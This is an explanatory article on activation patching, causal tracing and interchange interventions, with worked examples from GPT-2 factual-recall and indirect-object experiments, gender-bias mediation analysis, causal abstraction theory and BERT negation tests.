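# Causal tracing, interchange interventions and activation patching: how they locate computation in neural networks

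## Copying activations from one run of a model into another

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes, and writes them over the corresponding numbers in a run on a second input. If the second run's output changes, the overwritten part influences it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks through their inner workings. Many papers use "activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" for the same thing, but strictly, activation patching is the general term that covers the other two. In causal tracing, the researcher damages a prompt with random noise and then restores single pieces of the computation. An interchange intervention is a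 formally defined swap between two inputs, originally meant to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Such a model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments, has twelve layers.

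Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The additions come from attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head carries information between positions. It computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. The head is said to "attend" to positions with high weights. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The outputs of heads and MLPs and the states of the residual stream are all called activations.

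Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(i, l) is what its MLP adds. The additive form is convenient for patching because a researcher can replace one term and leave the layer's other terms alone. It also means that the final state of the stream equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out.

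To make a prediction, the model takes the final state at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, a raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model predicts from the last position because attention runs only backwards. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the last position the only one with access to the whole input.

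### Reading an activation and changing it

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a basic goal of the field as localisation, or finding the specific components responsible for a particular function. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", localisation means finding the layers, positions and components between the embeddings and the logits where the model maps the landmark to its city.

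Researchers usually look for information in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from an activation, such as the city in which a landmark stands. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may hold information by coincidence, and that it is hard to tell what the model has learned from what the probe has learned.

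*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) illustrates this difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an earlier transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The right answer depends on which word is more general and on whether the sentence contains "not". Probes could identify the relation between the two words at 34 of the 36 places the researchers examined, and did so much better than probes trained on random labels. Because the probes succeeded nearly everywhere, they gave little indication of which places the model relied on for its answer.

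Researchers can directly test whether a model uses an activation by changing it while keeping the weights and the prompt fixed. If the model uses it, the output should change. In a medical trial, researchers cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they have to compare groups of different people. Neural networks do not have this problem, as Vig and colleagues observe, because researchers can run the same model on the same text with or without any intervention. Any difference in the output then comes from the intervention.

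The researcher must also choose what to change the activation to. A value copied from a run on another prompt is at least one that the model itself produces when it reads real text. If the two prompts are nearly alike, the copied value will differ from the original mainly in what the researcher wants to study. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the activation's usual average. They also found the results noisy in practice.

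### The three runs

The standard experiment takes three passes through the model, which Zhang and Nanda illustrate with two landmarks.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher caches (saves) its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one chosen site with the cached one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Everything before that site stays as it was in the corrupted run, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the site, using the patched activation together with the unchanged ones. The researcher then compares the probability of "Paris" in the patched run with its probability in the corrupted run.

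The probabilities below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Prompt | Site overwritten | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | none | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | none | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in | output of a middle-layer MLP, last token of the landmark | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in | output of the same MLP, at "is" | 0.03 | 0.70 |

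The first patch raises "Paris" from 0.03 to 0.33, an effect of 0.30 out of a possible 0.77, although the word "Colosseum" is still in the prompt. The second patch does nothing. From these made-up figures one would conclude that this MLP passes on something about the identity of the landmark when it processes the end of the landmark's name, and that its output at "is" makes no difference to the answer. (Probability is only one of several possible scores, and many researchers prefer to work with logits.)

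The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation can be copied into the same position in the other run. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts that meet this condition, one of which pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto.

The experiment can only detect what differs between the prompts. Both landmark prompts are in English, so a component that represents only the language of the text will have much the same activation in both runs. Copying that activation across will have almost no effect, even if the model depends heavily on it. The size of the patched site also limits what the experiment can show. If the researcher overwrites the residual stream at every position after some layer, the patched run must reproduce the clean output exactly, because the remaining layers have no other input. This result doesn't help locate the computation.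 The informative cases are those where a small replacement has a large effect.

### From one swap to a map

Each patched run tests one site, so researchers search a model by repeating the swap at one site after another, starting each time from the same corrupted run. They plot the effects as a heat map, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. The bright cells mark the sites where restoring the clean activation does most to recover the clean answer.

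Meng and colleagues made maps of this kind for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged them over 1,000 factual statements. For the corrupted runs, they used noise instead of a second prompt. Two regions stood out. One was in the last layers at the last token, which they considered unsurprising because the model's prediction comes straight from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which they reported as a new discovery.

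The cells can also be attention heads. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so a full sweep takes 144 patched runs for every pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which takes 72,000 patched runs, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. This threshold is a convention that saves judging the plots by eye, and a different one would give a longer or shorter list of heads. The map also doesn't explain what the model computes in a bright cell, so researchers usually need other evidence, such as where a head attends and what it writes.

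### Two test tasks

Much of the debate about these methods is based on two tasks. One is factual recall, in which the model has to complete a statement about the world. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt supplies the first two, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the model should supply the third, "Seattle". The answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights, and researchers want to find where this happens. On Zhang and Nanda's paired prompts, which cover facts such as who makes a product or which sport an athlete plays, GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49%.

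Indirect object identification (IOI) needs no knowledge of the world. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Papers label the indirect object (Mary) IO and the two mentions of the subject (John) S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and its mean probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, presumably because it counts a prompt as correct only when the right name outscores the whole vocabulary, not just the other name.

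IOI owes its place in the literature to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for it. A circuit is the part of a model's computation responsible for some behaviour, and this one consists of 26 attention heads. In outline it lists the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. Four types of head come up again and again (the usual notation is layer.head, counting from zero, so that 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9):

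- Duplicate token heads act at S2, the second "John". They attend back to S1 and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the last token. They attend to S2, pick up the signal and pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the last token. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, which raises its logit.
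- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model to hedge, and so avoid heavy losses when it is wrong.

The remaining heads include two types that help detect the repeated name and backup name movers that take over when a researcher disables the regular ones.

Because the IOI circuit is documented in such detail, it has become a convenient benchmark for patching methods. Researchers can try a new variant and check whether it finds the known heads. But the circuit may be incomplete, so a method that finds a head outside it is not necessarily wrong. When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently.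 For some sets, the resulting logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the model's original logit difference.

### How the names arose

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. The method comes from statistics, where it separates a treatment's effect through an intermediate variable from its effect by other routes. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables, and studied how they affect the model's choice between "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that".

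The term "interchange intervention" dates from the same year. Geiger and colleagues cited the work on mediation but started from a different idea, that one can treat an algorithm as a causal model and test whether a network responds to swaps as the algorithm would. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for their work on facts and acknowledged that they had based it on mediation analysis. Later that year, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and a finer variant, path patching, which restricts a swap to chosen routes through the network.

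By 2023 several of these terms were being used as synonyms. Zhang and Nanda introduce activation patching as "also known as causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis or representation denoising". Usage still varies. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists both causal tracing and activation patching as standard tools for localisation, and treats interchange interventions as part of a broader framework for relating a network's computations to explanations that people can follow.

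## Causal tracing and the indirect effect

Causal tracing takes its measure of importance, the indirect effect, from causal mediation analysis. Vig and colleagues explain this method with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the treatment influences and that in turn influences the outcome.

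The analysis defines three effects:

- The total effect is how much a patient's health changes when they take the drug, with whatever aspirin follows from it.
- The direct effect is the change when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when the patient does not take the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

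A patched run measures the indirect effect for a single prompt, whereas a medical trial cannot measure it in a single patient. The patched site is the mediator. It takes its value from the run on the changed input, while the prompt stays the same.

### Pronouns after "The nurse said that"

In the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, the treatment is a one-word change to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or attention head. The outcome y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. The set-gender treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and raises y to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues express the total effect as the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14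 − 1, or about 92.6.

The indirect effect of one neuron is the change in y when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". The direct effect is the change in y when the prompt contains "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value.

Combining 17 templates with 169 professions gave 2,873 prompts. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The size of these averages means little in itself, because the effect is computed from a ratio, which has no upper limit and becomes very large when the model initially gives the unexpected pronoun almost no probability. In GPT-2 small, the average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

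The indirect effects were sparse. Replacing only the 4% of neurons with the largest individual effects changed y as much as replacing all the neurons. More than half of that 4% were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

The attention-head experiments used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he", and the mediators are the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Replacing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of replacing them all, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The important neurons were therefore at the bottom of the network, while the important heads were in the middle. The difference fits the tasks, since the profession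 word itself carries the bias in the first, while the second requires the model to link a pronoun to one of two nouns.

In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This is not guaranteed in a transformer, although Vig and colleagues found that it held approximately for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time and added up the results would miss nearly all of the effect.

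### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues applied the same analysis to factual recall. Their outcome is the probability of the correct object o, and their mediators are the states h(i, l) of the residual stream. The procedure uses the usual three runs:

1. The clean run, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", gives P[o], the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the model's token embeddings. The other embeddings stay intact, but the noise spreads to later positions through attention. The researcher records the new probability, P\*[o], where the asterisk stands for the corrupted run.
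3. In the patched run, the embeddings carry the same noise, but the researcher overwrites one state h(i, l) with its clean value. This gives P\*, clean h(i, l)[o].

The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are then differences between these probabilities:

TE = P[o] − P\*[o]

IE = P\*, clean h(i, l)[o] − P\*[o]

This is Pearl's indirect effect, with the damaged prompt as the untreated patient and the intact subject name as the drug. The input stays untreated, while the mediator takes the value it would have had under treatment. Meng and colleagues chose not to report direct effects, which they found noisy and uninformative.

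The noise has to be strong. When its standard deviation was equal to that of the embeddings, rather than three times as large, the probability of the right answer barely fell, so there was little to restore.

The main experiment in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, each run with ten different noise samples. The average probability of the correct token fell from 27.0% in the clean runs to about 8.5% in the corrupted ones. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

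At the last token of the subject, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15 of 48. Restoring one vector thus recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. (An appendix gives 15.0% as the average restored probability at this peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. It also gives 15.0% for the MLPs, so this may be an error.) The best layer varies between facts. Choosing the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt raised the probability to 19.5% on average, though picking the maximum of many noisy values always raises the result somewhat.

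They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately, ten layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%, which is a larger gain than restoring MLP outputs produced anywhere. The evidence that MLPs matter more than attention therefore applies to the subject's last token, not to the whole computation.

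### Freezing the MLPs

A large effect at the last subject token has two possible explanations, and the basic trace gives the same result for both. The restored state might already contain the answer, which later positions only copy. Or it might contain the subject's identity, from which MLPs in later layers at the same position compute the answer.

Meng and colleagues tried to separate them by freezing the MLPs. They saved the MLP outputs at the chosen token during the corrupted run. They then restored the clean state h(i, l) as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that token to the saved values. In every layer k above l, the update at position i becomes

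h(i, k) = h(i, k−1) + a(i, k) + m\*(i, k)

where m\*(i, k) is the MLP output from the corrupted run. The restored state can now influence the answer only along paths that avoid the MLPs at that token. Pearl's term for such a quantity is a path-specific effect.

With the MLPs frozen, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that the low-layer states are useful because the middle-layer MLPs process them, and that by the higher layers the result is already in the residual stream. The ordinary heat map cannot show how the role of the states changes across layers.

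However, the experiment makes the model combine a clean state with frozen MLP outputs that were computed for a garbled name, which never happens in normal use. Some of the lost effect may come from this mismatch rather than from a missing step in the recall.

### The localised factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on these traces. When the model processes the last token of a subject's name, each middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. These outputs add up in the residual stream over several layers. Attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers doesn't matter, so any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. They tested the idea by editing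 the weights of a single MLP.

Their individual traces include exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the maker of Windows Media Player, it is "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is mainly "Madame". The first two cases fit the hypothesis easily, since the early word nearly settles the answer. The third is harder to fit, because a French title makes a French city a likely answer, and a model could predict one without having stored anything about this woman.

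### Noise on the relation instead of the subject

Causal tracing tracks only the information that the noise has destroyed. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this by adding the noise to the relation, such as "is a citizen of", instead of the subject. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect was now concentrated at the last token of the relation, which is also the last token of the prompt. The effect averaged over layers was 2.23 points there and 0.04 at the last subject token. The result was similar in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In Llama 2, the peak was in the same place but reached only 0.06 points.

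Liu and colleagues conclude that earlier work had neglected the relation, but the architecture explains much of the contrast. If the relation comes after the subject, the states at the subject's tokens cannot depend on it. They are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them cannot change anything. A strong effect at the last token is also unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there. The experiment is therefore no evidence against the site that Meng and colleagues found, but it does narrow the interpretation of their map. The map shows where the model uses information about the subject when the rest of the prompt is intact, but not where it uses the relation, which is also part of the fact.

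### Traces on later models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. Whether newer models show the same pattern is still an open question. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention at the last subject token was more prominent there. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the traces and the freezing experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most in layers 3 to 10.

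Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts for each. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar peak in the early MLPs. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and in versions of them that DeepSeek had trained further, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. The researchers then froze the layers where each kind of module had its most concentrated effects, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

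| Model | Loss with attention frozen | Loss with MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test the Qwen models depend on their MLPs about as much as the others do. Choe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Qwen recalls facts mainly through early attention. They argue that freezing attention is a weak test, because information can bypass the frozen layers. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, blocking early attention did substantial damage in Qwen.

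Both results would also make sense if early attention gathers the parts of the name and the MLPs then look up the fact. Restoring the attention output would help because the MLPs can use it, and freezing the MLPs would remove that benefit. Zeroing whole blocks is also a cruder intervention than copying activations, and it did not separate the model families cleanly, since early attention was also important in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

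A second study supports the more moderate reading. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) started with 1,209 facts and kept those that each model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found an early contribution from attention, but it was secondary to the MLPs.

Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks. In an ordinary language model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the complete name, which could be the whole reason the effect appears there. Masked diffusion models are a good test of this hypothesis because every position can draw on the whole text. Park and Jo added noise to the subject as usual, appended eight blanks to the prompt, and measured the probability of the answer at the first blank.

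The peak was again in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, both in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and in Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5. The LLaDA result is stronger evidence because Dream may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5.

The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo divide each indirect effect by the total effect to get the share of the damage that a restored state repairs. For the third of facts that each model answered most confidently, this share peaked at 86% in LLaMA-3-8B and 77% in Qwen2.5-7B, but at 53% in Dream and 31% in LLaDA. (The GPT-2 XL averages, 8.7 points out of 18.6, give about 47%, although a ratio of averages can differ from an average of ratios.) The gap remained when they compared facts that the models gave similar probabilities, so it does not just reflect lower confidence. They infer that diffusion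 models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Other researchers have adapted the procedure to new architectures. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller networks and use only a few of them for any token. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech. All this work requires access to a model's activations, and the models that give outside researchers this access are small by 2026 standards.

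### Recall, heuristics and guesses

All these studies select prompts that the model answers correctly, but a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it has memorised her birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL. The model probably relied on such a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised the answer.

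They built separate sets of prompts for four situations:

- **Exact recall:** the model answers correctly and consistently across paraphrases, the subject is well known, and the researchers' filters detect no shortcut.
- **Heuristics:** the model answers consistently about invented people, so it cannot have memorised anything about them.
- **Guesswork:** the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but changes it when the wording changes.
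- **Generic text:** the prompt is the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a fact.

The researchers traced 1,000 prompts of each kind in GPT-2 XL. Only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic text, the strongest effects were in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position stood out. They reached the same conclusions with two Llama 2 models.

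Causal tracing on a mixture of prompts that the model answered by recall, heuristics or guesswork, in roughly equal parts, produced an average map much like the one Meng and colleagues had published. Yet two thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore make a mechanism look typical when the model uses it for only a minority of them.

This supports the hypothesis, since the peak appears when the model needs its memory and disappears when there is nothing to recall. The original study had no such control. The four situations also differ enough that a small classifier given only the tracing results identified the right one in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

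But the categories are imperfect. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL are paraphrases of only 191 facts, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts. They also found that the traces within a category depended on how much probability the model gave its answer, so some of the contrast between categories may reflect confidence. Park and Jo's results make it less likely that confidence explains the whole contrast. In each of their four models, the peak was higher for the most confident third of facts than for the least confident third, but its location was the same. In guesswork, by contrast, the strongest effect moves to the end of the prompt.

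## Interchange interventions and tests of a proposed algorithm

A causal trace identifies states that influence an answer, but researchers need other evidence to say what those states represent. Researchers originally used interchange interventions to test hypotheses about this. The researcher writes down an algorithm that would solve the task and works out how its output would change if an intermediate result were different. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether the network's output changes in the same way.

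### Two causal models and an alignment

The theory behind the method treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Whatever depends on that variable changes accordingly.

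A neural network fits this definition, with its neurons as the variables and its weights and activation functions as the mechanisms. In one sense, researchers already have a complete causal account of any network whose weights they can read, but a list of millions of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand the network. An algorithm for the same task may have only a few variables, each with a clear meaning. The theory calls the network the low-level model, L, and the algorithm the high-level model, H.

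An alignment (in this context nothing to do with human values) is a proposed matching between the two. It has two parts:

- **A grouping, Π.** It divides the network's neurons into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm. A leftover group holds the neurons that the alignment ignores.
- **A translation, π.** For each group, it maps patterns of activation to values of the matching variable.

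The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always correspond:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and Solve(L_i) is the full set of values that the neurons take under it. The function τ uses the alignment to translate these into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result therefore gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. When each variable has its own separate group of neurons, as here, this relation is called constructive abstraction.

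### The formal definition

An interchange intervention fixes some variables to the values they take on other inputs. For a causal model M, source inputs s₁ to s_k, and sets of variables X₁ to X_k that do not overlap and contain no input variables, Geiger and colleagues define it as

IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, s_k⟩, ⟨X₁, …, X_k⟩) = ⋃_j Proj_Xj(Solve(M_sj))

In the formula, M_sj is the model running on source input s_j, and Solve lists the value of every variable in that run. Proj_Xj keeps only the values of the variables in X_j, and the union sign collects these values from all the sources. The result is a list of values to hold fixed while the model runs on the base input.

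An interchange intervention with one source and one set of variables is an ordinary patched run. The formal definition also allows several sources at once, and Geiger and colleagues use it and its extensions to express mediation analysis and path patching as special cases. Because the definition applies to any causal model, a researcher can make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. The algorithm's output after the swap is the prediction for the network's output after the corresponding swap.

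The researcher doesn't have to specify the whole translation π in advance, only the groups of neurons and how the network encodes inputs and outputs. If the algorithm's variable is True for some input, then the pattern in the matching neurons on that input means True. If two inputs produce the same pattern but the algorithm's variable differs between them, the alignment is wrong. A pattern that no input produces has no meaning under the alignment, which is one reason to copy values from real runs instead of inventing them.

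### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if the shapes are equal in both pairs or in neither, and False if they are equal in only one. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and returns True when they have the same value.

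Take a base and a source input that both give False, and copy the value of "first pair equal" from the source into the base:

| Run of the algorithm | First pair equal | Second pair equal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with "first pair equal" from the source | False | False | True |

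The output after the swap is True, although each input alone gives False. Because the two answers are the same, checking only whether the source's answer reappears in the patched run would reveal nothing. The algorithm's prediction provides a better test because it could easily be wrong. If the swapped neurons held the finished answer, copying them would replace one False with another, and the output would stay False.

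One successful swap is still weak evidence when there are only two possible outputs. In this example, copying "second pair equal" would also give True, so the swap cannot show which of the two variables the neurons represent. A source in which neither pair is equal, such as square, triangle, triangle, square, can distinguish them. Copying "first pair equal" from this source into the same base gives True, while copying "second pair equal" leaves that variable unchanged and the output False.

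Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. Two numbers encode each shape. In the first hidden layer, four neurons carry the differences between the shapes of the first pair, and four others do the same for the second pair. Let s be the total absolute difference within the first pair and t the total within the second. The later layers compute

|s − t| − (1 − ε)(s + t)

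where ε is a small positive number. The result is positive when exactly one pair is equal, so a positive value should mean False. (The paper as printed attaches it to the output neuron for True, which would reverse every answer. The two labels have probably changed places.)

With the paper's codes, the difference between a triangle and a square is 1.617. For the base input, s is 0 and t is 1.617. The result is 1.617ε, which is positive and means False. Overwriting the first four hidden neurons with their values from the source also raises s to 1.617. The result becomes −3.234(1 − ε), which is negative and means True, as the algorithm predicts.

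The four neurons contain more information than the algorithm needs. Their values depend on which shapes differ, whereas the variable "first pair equal" is False for every unequal pair. The alignment maps all the neurons' patterns for unequal pairs to False, which is how a short algorithm can be an exact abstraction of a more complicated network.

The task has only 81 possible inputs, so the alignment can be tested exhaustively. Swapping one variable gives 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues provide code confirming that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

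### What a site could contain

When a task has more possible outputs, each swap can separate more hypotheses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two, then add the third. To test whether a site holds the intermediate sum, one can copy its activation from a source input, (4, 5, 6), into a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

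Other hypotheses about the site lead to different results:

| What the site contributes to the answer | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

Measuring only how far the output moves towards the source's answer would rank the last row highest. An output of 12 would count as a partial success, even though it is exactly what the proposed algorithm requires.

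The example also shows that a site represents a value only if the network uses the site as a source of information about that value. In a fully connected network, the activation at this site may well depend on the third number, and a probe might recover the number from it. But if the output after every swap contains the base's third number and never the source's, the network does not use the site for that information. The algorithm can then leave out the connection from the third number to this site, even though the connection exists in the network.

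### BERT and the word "not"

The first interchange interventions, in Geiger and colleagues' 2020 study of BERT, tested an algorithm with a single intermediate variable. BERT judged sentence pairs from MoNLI (Monotonicity Natural Language Inference), a dataset the researchers built. In 1,202 of its 2,678 examples, the noun that differs between the two sentences is within the scope of "not", which reverses the direction of the inference. For example, "holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers".

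After training on a standard inference dataset, BERT judged 94.4% of the examples without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently answering as if the "not" were absent. Further training on some of the negated examples raised its accuracy to 90.0% on others whose changed nouns did not occur in that training set.

The proposed algorithm first determines which noun is more general and stores the result in a variable called *lexrel* (for "lexical relation"). It then returns the reverse of this value if the sentences contain "not", and the value itself otherwise. Suppose the base goes from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers", and the source goes from "a pug" to "a dog" with no negation. In both cases the second sentence follows from the first. But if *lexrel* is copied from the source into the base, the second sentence of the base should no longer follow, because the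 "not" now reverses a specific-to-general relation.

The researchers considered 36 candidate sites, which they had also examined with probes. These covered twelve layers at each of three tokens, namely the changed noun in each sentence and a special token that BERT uses for classification. Running every possible swap at every site would have taken too much computation, so the researchers first ran a random selection of swaps and chose the most promising site, the third layer at the changed noun of the second sentence. They then swapped activations there between every pair of examples, which took about 7 million runs.

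The algorithm did not describe BERT's behaviour on the whole dataset, but a simple search found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap between two members had the predicted result. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸.

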